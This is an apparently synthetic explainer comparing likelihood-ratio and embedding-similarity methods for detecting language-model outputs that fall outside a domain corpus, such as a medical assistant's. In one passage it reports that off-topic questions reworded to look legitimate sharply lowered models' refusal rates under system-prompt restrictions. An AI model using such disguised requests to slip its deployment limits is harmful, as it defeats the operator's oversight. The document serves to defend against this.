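# Detecting Language Model Outputs Outside a Domain Corpus: Likelihoods or Embedding Similarity

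## What it means for an output to fall outside a domain corpus

Out-of-domain detection means recognising text that is not the kind a system is meant to produce. Organisations need it when they deploy a language model for a narrow purpose, such as answering patients' questions about their health, because the model was trained on a large part of the web and can also write love poems, computer code and tax advice when asked.

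Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give three reasons why an operator should care about outputs outside the domain. Outsiders can use the system as a free general assistant, leaving the operator to pay for the computing. They can also coax an embarrassing answer out of it and publish the result. And where the law requires the operator to validate the system, validation is nearly impossible if the system may talk about anything. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, go further and say an assistant has lost control if it answers a harmless question it was forbidden to answer. This is a strong claim to make about, for example, a health chatbot that names the capital of France, but it explains why people test for harmless off-topic answers.

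### The domain, the corpus and the forbidden outputs

The domain is every text that would be acceptable as an output. For a health chatbot, it contains all sensible answers to health questions, including answers nobody has written yet, so no one can list them all. The operator instead has a corpus, which is a finite sample of these texts.

The outputs an operator wants to prevent form a smaller set than all the outputs outside the domain. To decide whether a text belongs in this forbidden set, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an adversary would have a motive to obtain it and whether it could harm users, the operator or anyone else. Instructions for tax fraud meet both criteria. A love poem harms no reader, but users ask for poems often enough to strain the operator's servers, so an operator might forbid those too. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, is not medical advice, but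 nobody would attack a system to get it and it does no damage. A detector that lets it through has misjudged the domain, but the error doesn't matter to the operator. The forbidden set, like the domain, can't be listed in full, so Emde and colleagues test against a finite sample of off-topic text.

A corpus can misrepresent its domain by omitting material that belongs or including material that doesn't. Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers, as their corpus, then tested their system on medical and related questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects. The system frequently rejected correct answers that were in the domain, because many of them looked unlike anything in PubMedQA. PubMedQA also contains a question, which *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reprints, about mitochondria in the leaves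 of the lace plant. An operator who used PubMedQA as the corpus for a patient chatbot would be treating plant cell biology as on topic.

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, distinguish semantic shift, where new text differs from a sample in content, from non-semantic shift, where the content is similar but the style or source differs. An operator mostly wants to catch new content and tolerate new style, but detectors respond to both. When Emde and colleagues prepared a set of newsgroup posts for another of their experiments, they removed headers, odd spacing and strings of symbols, because a model could otherwise have told the posts from other text by their formatting rather than their subject.

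Whether an output is out of domain does not depend on whether it is true or harmful. An out-of-domain statement that the sky is blue is still true, and an out-of-domain plan for tax fraud might work. An in-domain output can also be wrong. PubMedQA includes the question "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?", and *MedCite* (2025) lists the correct answer as yes. A paragraph arguing that the procedure has no value would be wrong by that standard but would still be in-domain medical text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. The small model they use for scoring often cannot tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so the method can silence a system but probably cannot align it. To support restricting models to their domain, they also cite a meal-planning app that produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. The example fits poorly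 because a meal planner is supposed to produce recipes, so a detector of off-topic text might well have let them pass.

### Checking the output instead of the prompt

Many operators try to keep a model on topic by giving it standing instructions about which questions to refuse. Lei and colleagues tested this approach by setting up 21 assistants on each of 20 openly available models, with instructions that spelled out allowed and forbidden behaviour, and asking them off-topic exam questions. They then had a language model reword each question to resemble a legitimate request for the same information. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B refused 69.73% of the original English questions and 4.21% of the reworded ones. For Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B, the rate fell from 99.32% to 28.70%. Among the larger models, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused the most reworded questions, 76.44%, but it also refused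 more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Newer models may do better.

Checking the output avoids much of the problem of disguised questions. A useful answer to a question about medieval trade has to contain something about medieval trade, however innocently the user phrases the question. Some of the disguise may carry over into the answer, which makes the answer harder to check.

A detector that checks only the output lacks the context of the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax questions. "Once a year" is a fine answer to a user who asks how often a tax report is due, but it could also answer a user who asks how often to shower, and the detector cannot distinguish the two cases from those three words. They propose training the chatbot to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. Another drawback of checking outputs is that the system must generate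 the text before it can reject it.

### Tokens and likelihoods

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, software draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

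The same probabilities can score a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. The likelihood of an output $y$ with $N$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$L(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} l(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)$$

Here $l$ is the model's next-token probability. A four-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.036.

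A text's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Forty tokens with probability 0.1 each give a likelihood of $10^{-40}$, even if the text is ordinary. People therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and often divide by the number of tokens so that a long answer does not appear to fall outside the corpus just because it is long. Unusual names and figures also lower the likelihood of ordinary text, which is one reason to compare the likelihoods under two models (the log-likelihood ratio) instead of relying on one.

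A model can also score an output without the prompt. Emde and colleagues do this with their guide model, a small model they use only for scoring, whose likelihood $G(y)$ does not depend on the prompt $x$. A hostile prompt can therefore influence the guide model's score only by changing the output, and their mathematical guarantees depend on this.

### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, whose length is the same whether the text is a sentence or a page. One method that Lang and colleagues describe computes a vector for each token in its context and averages these vectors into one for the whole sentence.

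The individual numbers in an embedding mean little, but a good encoder places similar texts close together. If an embedding had only two numbers, a paragraph on kidney failure might be at (0.9, 0.1), one on dialysis at (0.8, 0.2) and a sonnet at (0.1, 0.9). The first two points are much closer to each other than either is to the sonnet. Which texts count as similar depends on how the encoder's developers trained it. Subject matter usually has a large effect on the vector, but tone, length and layout can also change it.

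An embedding discards most of the exact wording, whereas a likelihood is the probability of one exact sequence of tokens. Two paraphrases can therefore have nearly the same embedding and very different likelihoods.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Lang and colleagues describe a common design as an encoder followed by a scoring function. They distinguish scores based on a model's predicted probabilities from scores based on its internal features, such as distances between embeddings. Most of the systems they survey sort text into labelled categories, but a domain corpus usually has no such labels.

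The ten outputs below are invented examples from a medical assistant, and their scores are also invented. A higher score means the text is more foreign to the domain corpus, and the hypothetical detector rejects every output that scores above 2.5.

| Output | In the domain? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a trial of statins after stroke | yes | 0.8 | accept |
| Advice on when to repeat a blood test | yes | 1.1 | accept |
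| Side effects of a common antibiotic | yes | 1.5 | accept |
| "About ten million people a year", on tourism | no | 1.8 | accept (wrong) |
| Explanation of a rare skin disease | yes | 2.0 | accept |
| History of a canal | no | 2.7 | reject |
| Chatty note on resting a sprained ankle | yes | 3.1 | reject (wrong) |
| Rules of a card game | no | 3.4 | reject |
| Love poem | no | 4.0 | reject |
| Plan for tax fraud | no | 4.6 | reject |

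The false rejection rate is the share of in-domain outputs that the detector rejects, here one in five, or 20%. The true rejection rate is the share of out-of-domain outputs that it rejects, here four in five, or 80%. Both rates fall as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 3.2, the detector accepts the ankle note, so the false rejection rate drops to zero. But it also accepts the canal output, so the true rejection rate drops to 60%. At 1.7, it rejects every out-of-domain output but also 40% of the in-domain ones. A true rejection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false rejection rate. In several of their tests, Emde and colleagues fix the false rejection rate at 10% and report the results.

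How often a rejection is correct depends on how common off-topic outputs are, so neither rate shows it alone. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which ten are off topic. At the rates in the table, the detector rejects eight of those ten and also 198 on-topic outputs.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-domain text has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-domain one, with ties counted as half. The out-of-domain text has the higher score in 22 of the table's 25 such pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88, where 1 would be perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the other three pairs, the tourism answer scores lower than the skin disease text and the ankle note, and the canal text scores lower than the ankle note. The AUROC averages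 over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so a detector with a high AUROC can still do badly at the strict threshold a service needs.

### A medical assistant as the running example

Emde and colleagues built a medical question-answering system that has a clear example of each of these parts. Their corpus is PubMedQA, with about 200,000 question-answer pairs for training and 1,000 held back for testing. Each question is the title of a biomedical research article or is derived from one, and its long answer is the conclusion of the article's abstract. According to *PubMedQA* (2019), the paper that introduced the collection, these answers average a little over 40 words.

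The out-of-domain text came from answers in SQuAD, which *Sequence tagging for biomedical extractive question answering* (2021) describes as a set of Wikipedia articles with crowdsourced questions. Articles on medical and biological subjects were removed first, including those on antibiotics, the Black Death and chloroplasts. Answers that could have belonged to either domain were also removed, such as "10 million people every year", which could answer a question about geography or state how common a disease is.

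The general model, Llama-3-8B, writes the answers. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the guide model has 184 million. Emde and colleagues trained the guide model from scratch on PubMedQA, so it never processed the wider web. They then trained it further on Llama-3-8B's answers to PubMedQA questions to adapt it to the style of the text it will score. The two training steps together took about two hours on eight H100 processors.

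The two sides of this test differ in length and genre as well as subject. PubMedQA answers are conclusions from research abstracts, while SQuAD answers come from an encyclopedia and tend to be much shorter. Emde and colleagues found that the difference in length distorted some of their comparisons, and they repeated one of them on samples with matched lengths, but the difference in genre remains. A detector could separate the two collections well by recognising the style of research abstracts. An operator whose patients write and expect plain English would discover this only through false rejections.

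Those who favour likelihoods consider a language model trained on the corpus the best available description of the domain. They count an output as outside the domain when this model gives it a much lower probability than the general model does. Others favour embeddings because they think a good encoder already captures what texts are about, and they count an output as outside the domain when its vector is too far from the corpus vectors.

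## The case for scoring outputs by likelihood

To score outputs by likelihood, the operator first trains a language model on the domain corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each corpus token given the tokens before it. The model learns what makes the corpus predictable, such as its vocabulary, stock phrases and, in a medical corpus, which drugs appear with which diseases.

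Scoring outputs by likelihood doesn't require anyone to choose a measure of similarity. An embedding detector depends on what the encoder's developers counted as similar and on how the operator measures distance, while a likelihood follows from the corpus and the training. The log-likelihood also has one term per token, so if an answer about kidney failure turns into a recipe halfway through, the operator can see where the probabilities drop.

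There is a statistical argument for the method as well. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, set out the standard result that raising the average log-likelihood of the training data brings the model closer to the true distribution of that data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

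$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{in}} \,\|\, G) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log G(y_i) - H(P_{\text{in}})$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the true distribution of in-domain text, $G$ is the model, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the corpus texts, and the entropy $H(P_{\text{in}})$ does not depend on the model. With enough text and a flexible enough model, $G$ should approach $P_{\text{in}}$. But the sum includes only corpus texts, so training limits the probabilities of off-topic texts only in total, because the probabilities of all texts have to add up to 1.

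### Likelihood under a single model

The simplest detector rejects an output when its likelihood under the domain model is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this idea for neural networks in 1994. For text, the score is often given as perplexity, the likelihood raised to the power $-1/N$ for a text of $N$ tokens. The four-token answer in the previous section had a likelihood of 0.036, so its perplexity is about 2.3. This means the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as for a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A high perplexity is supposed to mean that the text is unlike the corpus.

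Scoring by likelihood can fail badly, as a test on images showed. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. New photographs of animals and vehicles scored 3.464, and the house numbers scored 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference averages about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, and each bit doubles the likelihood. Two other types of model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

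Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in DNA, which is closer to text because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. They trained a model on sequences from known classes of bacteria and tested whether it gave lower likelihoods to sequences from other classes. The AUROC was 0.626, not far above chance. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters in a sequence that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from another class could score well on its letter frequencies alone, even if it contained none of the patterns specific to the known classes. Ren and colleagues suggest that common words such as "the" and "of" play a similar role in text.

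Differences in length cause the most extreme failures of likelihood scoring on text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used newsgroup posts as the domain and sentences from film reviews as the out-of-domain text in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. When they scored both by likelihood under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.008, which means the film sentence had a higher likelihood than the newsgroup post in over 99% of pairs. The posts were much longer, and that alone made them less probable.

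Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens fixes this error but leaves others. Suppose an output consists of "The sky is blue." three times, at five tokens each. A medical model might give each token of the first copy a probability of 0.01, which is a negative log-likelihood of 6.64 bits. The repeats are easy to predict, so the model might give each of their tokens a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The average over all 15 tokens is 2.3 bits. Real medical text with a probability of 0.05 per token averages 4.3 bits, so the detector would rate the repeated sentence as much better medical text.

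Ordinary differences in genre also shift the average likelihood. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for recognising machine-written text, gives mean log-likelihoods for human writing of -2.08 on web text and -2.44 on academic text, because academic prose is harder to predict. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares language-model likelihoods with the confidence of classifiers on 14 pairs of English datasets. The likelihoods were better than classifier confidence at detecting changes in background features such as style, but worse at detecting changes in meaning, which matter more to an operator who cares about subject matter.

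### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the simple rule could fail even with a model that matched the true distribution exactly. If they are right, better models may not remove the failures above, all of which involve imperfect models.

Their argument concerns continuous data, where the model computes a density, the amount of probability per unit of volume. Density depends on the coordinates. If someone stretches part of the space, the same probability covers more volume and the density falls. For an invertible change of coordinates $f$, the rule is

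$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where the last factor corrects for the local stretching. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable $f$ can give every point any density one likes. The new coordinates contain exactly the same information, so whether a point is an anomaly should not change, yet a detector with a density threshold would change its verdicts.

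The paper illustrates this with an artificial image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of near-black and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the dark shades cover a thousand times more colour volume than the white ones, so the two groups have equal density. A density threshold instead picks out one dark grey that is hard to see.

Language models assign probabilities, not densities, to token sequences. Rewriting every sequence in an invertible code leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the proof does not carry over to text, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. They maintain that a similar problem remains because someone has to decide which texts count as the same. The choice of tokens and the choice of language both affect the probabilities.

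Although the mathematics behind the objection is about continuous data, paraphrase makes the objection apply in full to text detectors that use a single likelihood. In a hypothetical medical corpus, one answer in a thousand is the sentence "Further studies are needed", always in those words. One answer in a hundred reports that a drug lowered blood pressure, but authors have 10,000 equally common ways to put it. A perfect model gives the stock sentence a probability of one in a thousand and each wording of the blood-pressure result one in a million. The stock sentence is therefore a thousand times more probable than any of those wordings, although its content is ten times rarer. More training would not change this, because the model's probabilities are already correct.

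A typicality test tries to fix this problem by accepting only texts whose average log-likelihood is close to the domain's average, so it rejects text that is too probable as well as text that is too improbable. It could catch the repeated sentence about the sky, but it would pass any off-topic text about as predictable as medical prose. Le Lan and Dinh show that it fails under changes of coordinates too.

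Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing one density by another. The stretching factor appears in both densities, so it cancels. In the paraphrase example, a second model that also spread its probability over the 10,000 wordings would give each of them a low likelihood too, and the ratio would no longer penalise the answer for having many paraphrases. To use the ratio, the operator has to assume explicitly what foreign text looks like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance when the foreign distribution could be anything.

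### The likelihood-ratio test

The argument for the ratio comes from a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose in-domain texts come from a distribution $P_{\text{in}}$ and foreign texts from a distribution $P_{\text{out}}$, and that the operator knows both. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that the best test rejects a text $y$ when

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(y)}{P_{\text{in}}(y)} > \tau$$

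for some threshold $\tau$. "Best" means that no other test with the same or a lower false rejection rate has a higher true rejection rate.

An invented system that can produce only four outputs shows why the ratio beats the likelihood.

| Output | $P_{\text{in}}$ | $P_{\text{out}}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to take a common drug | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| General remark about diet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
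| Reminder to book early | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Note on a rare disease | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Suppose the operator tolerates a false rejection rate of 10%. A detector that uses only $P_{\text{in}}$ rejects the least probable output first, which is the note on a rare disease. This wrongly rejects 5% of in-domain outputs and catches 5% of foreign ones. The detector can't also reject the reminder, because the false rejection rate would rise to 15%. The ratio test rejects only the reminder, so it wrongly rejects 10% of in-domain outputs and catches 60% of foreign ones.

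The general proof follows the same reasoning. Rejecting a text costs $P_{\text{in}}(y)$ in false rejections and gains $P_{\text{out}}(y)$ in true ones, so the operator should spend the budget where the gain per unit of cost is highest. Let $\phi(y)$ be 1 if the ratio test rejects $y$ and 0 if it accepts, and let $\phi'(y)$ be the same for any rival test. Then

$$\sum_y \big(\phi(y) - \phi'(y)\big)\big(P_{\text{out}}(y) - \tau P_{\text{in}}(y)\big) \ge 0$$

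No term in this sum can be negative. Where the second bracket is positive, the ratio test rejects, so the first bracket is 0 or 1. Elsewhere the ratio test accepts, so the first bracket is 0 or -1. Multiplying out shows that the ratio test's advantage in true rejections is at least $\tau$ times the difference in false rejections. So a rival whose false rejection rate is no higher than the ratio test's can't have a higher true rejection rate.

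The operator knows neither distribution. A model trained on the corpus can approximate $P_{\text{in}}$. $P_{\text{out}}$ is harder to approximate, because users can ask for anything and next month's off-topic requests may not resemble this month's. Zhang and colleagues call the approximation of $P_{\text{out}}$ a proxy and point out that every likelihood detector has one, even if its designers never mention it. Using one likelihood alone amounts to using a uniform proxy, which treats out-of-domain text as randomly typed text, though a system built on a language model rarely produces such text.

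Once a proxy replaces the true distribution, the lemma no longer guarantees that the test is the best one. How good the test is depends on how well the proxy orders the texts. This leaves more room than one might expect, because the proxy does not have to exclude in-domain text. Suppose a general model $L$ covers both kinds, with a share $\pi$ of in-domain text, so that $L = \pi P_{\text{in}} + (1-\pi)P_{\text{out}}$. Then

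$$\frac{L(y)}{P_{\text{in}}(y)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\frac{P_{\text{out}}(y)}{P_{\text{in}}(y)}$$

This rises whenever the true ratio rises, so it ranks texts in the same order as the true ratio. A model of general language can therefore replace a model of off-topic text, provided the off-topic text it covers resembles what users will actually get the system to produce.

Researchers in neighbouring fields make a similar substitution. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, assumes that a model's internal vectors follow a particular family of distributions, estimates the parameters and puts the estimates into the Neyman-Pearson formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the ratio of the two distributions without modelling either one, by learning to tell in-domain examples from foreign ones.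 This still requires a sample of foreign examples, and the operator has to guess when choosing that sample.

### Choosing the comparison model

Researchers have tried three main kinds of model for the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The models differ in what they assume about out-of-domain text and in which terms cancel.

Ren and colleagues used a background model, which learns from a damaged copy of the corpus. They replaced letters of DNA at random, usually 10% to 20% of them, which destroys the meaningful patterns but roughly preserves the overall statistics. They treat a text as a background part and a semantic part that are independent of each other. If the background model $B$ and the domain model $G$ predict the background part equally well, it drops out:

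$$\log\frac{B(y)}{G(y)} \approx \sum_{n \in S} \log\frac{b(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{g(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}$$

The sum covers only the positions $S$ that carry meaning, which nobody has to label, and $b$ and $g$ are the models' next-token probabilities. The cancellation is only approximate because the two parts are not independent in real sentences, where the choice of "the" or "of" depends on the nouns around it.

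Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied this method to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. Their domain was requests to a digital assistant, each about seven words long, on topics such as alarms and the weather. To train the background model, they replaced each word with probability 0.5 and tried three ways of drawing the replacement. They tested the method on ROSTD, a set of about 4,600 off-topic requests written by people for this purpose, and on SNIPS, where they held back some categories of request to use as out-of-domain text. The AUROC figures below are for detectors that use no category labels.

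| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model alone | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, all words equally likely as replacements | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, replacements drawn by word frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, replacements drawn by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always outperforms the plain likelihood, which is true on SNIPS but not on ROSTD, where two of the three background models lowered the AUROC, although they improved some other measures. The AUROC probably fell because the background model learns only the corpus vocabulary. An off-topic word that never appears in the corpus is improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels some of the evidence against it. An operator who has no off-topic examples to test on would also struggle to choose the right kind of noise, since the method that did best on SNIPS did worst on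 ROSTD.

Zhang and colleagues compare a pretrained model with a copy of it fine-tuned on the domain corpus, meaning that the copy is trained further on that text. They use a pretrained model for comparison because foreign text is usually coherent human language, which such a model already covers. Many operators already have a fine-tuned model and can download its base version, so they need no further training. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities effectively measures how much fine-tuning helped on a given text. Because the models start out identical, they should give similar probabilities on a love poem, and the log ratio should be near zero. On medical text, the fine-tuned copy should do better, which lowers the ratio.

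For question-answering systems, Zhang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model answer each question before scoring, because questions are often too short to judge. They compare ratios for the question, the answer, both together, and the answer given the question. The answer often shows that a question is outside the domain. When they asked MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, it calculated what percentage of states have one and concluded that the answer was 30.

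This approach depends on the base model assigning high likelihood to foreign text. In two of the spam collections that Zhang and colleagues tested, the plain likelihood beat the ratio, which they attribute to misspelled words in one and email headers in the other. The base model also assigns low likelihood to such text, so the ratio stays low. They also fine-tuned the comparison model on real spam, which makes it a much closer proxy for the lemma's $P_{\text{out}}$ but requires examples of what the operator wants to catch. The weakness with garbled text is tolerable for a medical assistant, since the forbidden outputs are rarely gibberish.

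Emde and colleagues divide an output's likelihood under the general model that wrote it by its likelihood under the guide model, $L(y \mid x)/G(y)$. The general model usually gives high probabilities to the tokens it chose, so a large ratio means that a model trained only on the domain would hardly ever have written the text. A Neyman-Pearson test would use the same ratio to decide which of the two models wrote the text, but the operator already knows that the general model did. Emde and colleagues also choose this ratio because it lets them prove a limit on what the system can output, which neither of the other comparisons was designed to do.

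Because Emde and colleagues train the guide from scratch, it should assign a love poem a very low probability, whereas Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model retains what it learned from the poetry in its original training data. Training from scratch should therefore widen the gap between medical and off-topic text. However, a small guide may also assign a low probability to difficult medical text, while the far more capable general model will not. This difference in ability then affects the ratio in the same way as a difference in topic. Emde and colleagues accept a guide with limited understanding because it only has to separate domain text from forbidden text, and the general model does the writing.

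Their comparison depends on the prompt. If a user pastes in a paragraph of medical advice and asks the assistant to repeat it, the general model may give every token a probability near 1. With a guide probability of 0.05 per token, the log ratio is then 4.3 bits per token, compared with 1 bit if the general model had composed the same paragraph at 0.1 per token. A detector could therefore reject the paragraph when it is copied and accept it when it is composed. Zhang and colleagues' ratio avoids this problem because both likelihoods are computed on the answer alone, without the prompt.

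Research on detecting machine-written text supports the use of a second model. Some detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, so they wrongly flag formal prose written by people. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that these false positives disappear when the score includes a reference model of human writing. With a version of GPT-2 tuned on a broad sample of human text as the reference, the AUROC against New York Times articles rose from 0.838 to 0.992 at the weighting that worked best. However, the correction made the detector worse at recognising text from other generators. Binoculars, a detector described in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), also uses two models. It divides a text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other.

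### Correcting for length

A log-likelihood ratio adds up over tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each in-domain token 0.05 and each out-of-domain token 0.01. Each in-domain token then adds $\log_2(0.1/0.05) = 1$ bit to the log ratio, and each out-of-domain token adds $\log_2(0.1/0.01) \approx 3.32$ bits.

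Suppose the operator rejects every output with a total above 20 bits, and the system produces a 30-token in-domain answer and a 5-token out-of-domain answer.

| Output | Tokens | Total | Limit of 20 bits | Per token | Limit of 2 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 30 | 30 bits | reject (wrong) | 1 bit | accept |
| Out-of-domain | 5 | 16.6 bits | accept (wrong) | 3.32 bits | reject |

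The fixed limit gets both wrong, and no other fixed limit would get both right, because it would have to be at least 30 bits and below 16.6. A limit of 2 bits per token allows the long answer 60 bits and the short one 10, and gets both right. Emde and colleagues therefore accept an output of $N$ tokens only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is the limit per token. On real outputs from their medical system, they also found that the log ratio depended on length and that dividing by length separated the two groups. The right value of $k$ depends on the models. For their medical test answers, the value that best separated the two groups was 5.35.

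Real tokens are less regular than those in the example, and short answers are a particular problem when only the general model receives the prompt. It can use the question to predict how the answer will begin, while the guide must predict the opening words without context. If this difference adds 10 bits to every answer, an in-domain answer of 5 tokens has a total of 15 bits, or 3 per token, and the detector wrongly rejects it for exceeding the limit of 2. For an in-domain answer of 100 tokens, the same 10 bits raise the average to only 1.1. Emde and colleagues suggest learning a more flexible limit, such as a polynomial in $N$. In this example, with a limit of $10 + 2N$ bits on the total, the detector would accept the short in-domain answer and still reject the out-of-domain one.

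Averaging also hides short off-topic passages in long answers. If 180 tokens of a 200-token answer are medical and 20 are about tax fraud, the average at the rates above is 1.23 bits and the detector accepts the whole answer. The operator could score shorter stretches separately, but averages over fewer tokens are noisier. *DetectRL-X* measures a standard deviation in mean log-likelihood of 0.83 for human-written texts of 64 tokens and 0.42 for those of 512. Those figures are for one model, and a ratio might vary less because some of the noise cancels.

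### What the operator needs

To compute the ratio, the operator needs token probabilities from both models. These are easy to get from a model on the operator's own machines, because standard software already computes them as part of the training loss. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. An operator who rents the general model could use an openly available model for the comparison instead. The result would no longer be the exact ratio of Emde and colleagues, so their proof would not apply, but it would still be a reasonable proxy for foreign text.

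The two models also have to tokenize text the same way, or the operator has to correct for the difference. If one model splits "endosonography" into two tokens and the other into five, their per-token average log-likelihoods are not comparable. A fine-tuned model and its base normally share a vocabulary, and an operator who trains a guide from scratch can give it the general model's vocabulary. With two unrelated models, the operator can compute the total log-likelihood of the same string under each and divide both by the number of characters.

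Training the guide requires a corpus large enough to learn from. Besides their medical guide, Emde and colleagues trained one with 33.7 million parameters on Shakespeare's plays and one with 109.3 million on newsgroup posts about computing. They did not try larger specialised guides, because few operators would have one. The operator also has to keep off-topic text out of the training data, since every tax question left in a medical corpus makes the guide assign a higher likelihood to other tax questions. Emde and colleagues added answers from the general model to their training data, and an operator who does the same has to keep off-topic text out of those answers too.

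## The case for measuring similarity to the corpus in embedding space

People who favour embeddings argue that the operator should use a pretrained encoder because it has processed far more text than any domain corpus contains. If the corpus texts occupy a recognisable region of the embedding space, that region describes the domain. The operator doesn't have to train a language model on the corpus or read the token probabilities of the model that wrote the output.

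Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, argue that the operator shouldn't fine-tune the encoder. They embedded newsgroup posts and several other collections with the encoder RoBERTa and found that the collections formed separate clusters. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort the posts by topic, the posts' single cluster split into several, and foreign texts landed in the gaps between them. Without fine-tuning, their detectors were nearly perfect when the foreign text came from another collection, but poor when both kinds of text came from one news collection and differed only in topic.

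Pretraining seems to matter. Lang and colleagues cite a comparison in which pretrained encoders were best at detecting out-of-domain text, while older representations, such as word counts, often did worse than chance.

### From corpus to threshold

The operator first splits the corpus into passages, because a single embedding of a whole chapter would obscure the differences between its parts. The passages should be about as long as the outputs, because length can affect the embedding. PubMedQA needs no splitting, since each answer is already a short paragraph.

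The next choice is how to get one vector per passage. An encoder computes a vector for every token at each of its layers, the successive stages of processing. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer vectors $g_n$ over the $N$ tokens of an output:

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n$$

They take these vectors from the summarisation or translation model that produced the output, so the embedding takes almost no extra computation. Uppaal and colleagues instead take the vector of a special token at the start of the text, from the second-to-last layer. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, average over all the layers because they think every layer has information useful for detection.

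The choice of layer can matter a lot. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) measured how far token vectors lay from those of ordinary English and used that distance to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The best layer was the ninth of twelve in one model, the eleventh in another and the sixth in a third, and all three models did much worse at the last layer. In the lower layers, the distance largely reflected how rare a word was, which would be a problem in medicine, where drug names are rare. Judging grammar is a different task from judging topic, so these layers may not suit an operator, but it makes sense to try several.

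The operator then embeds the whole corpus once and stores either the vectors (the index) or a summary such as their mean. For each new output, the software computes one embedding and a score.

To set the threshold, the operator scores in-domain texts that are not in the index and picks the value that accepts a chosen share of them. The texts have to come from outside the index because an indexed text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and a threshold set on such distances would reject almost everything new. Uppaal and colleagues accept 95% of these texts. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, accept at least 80%, because even carefully built collections can contain many outliers. Setting the threshold this way requires no off-topic text, but it doesn't measure how many off-topic outputs will be accepted.

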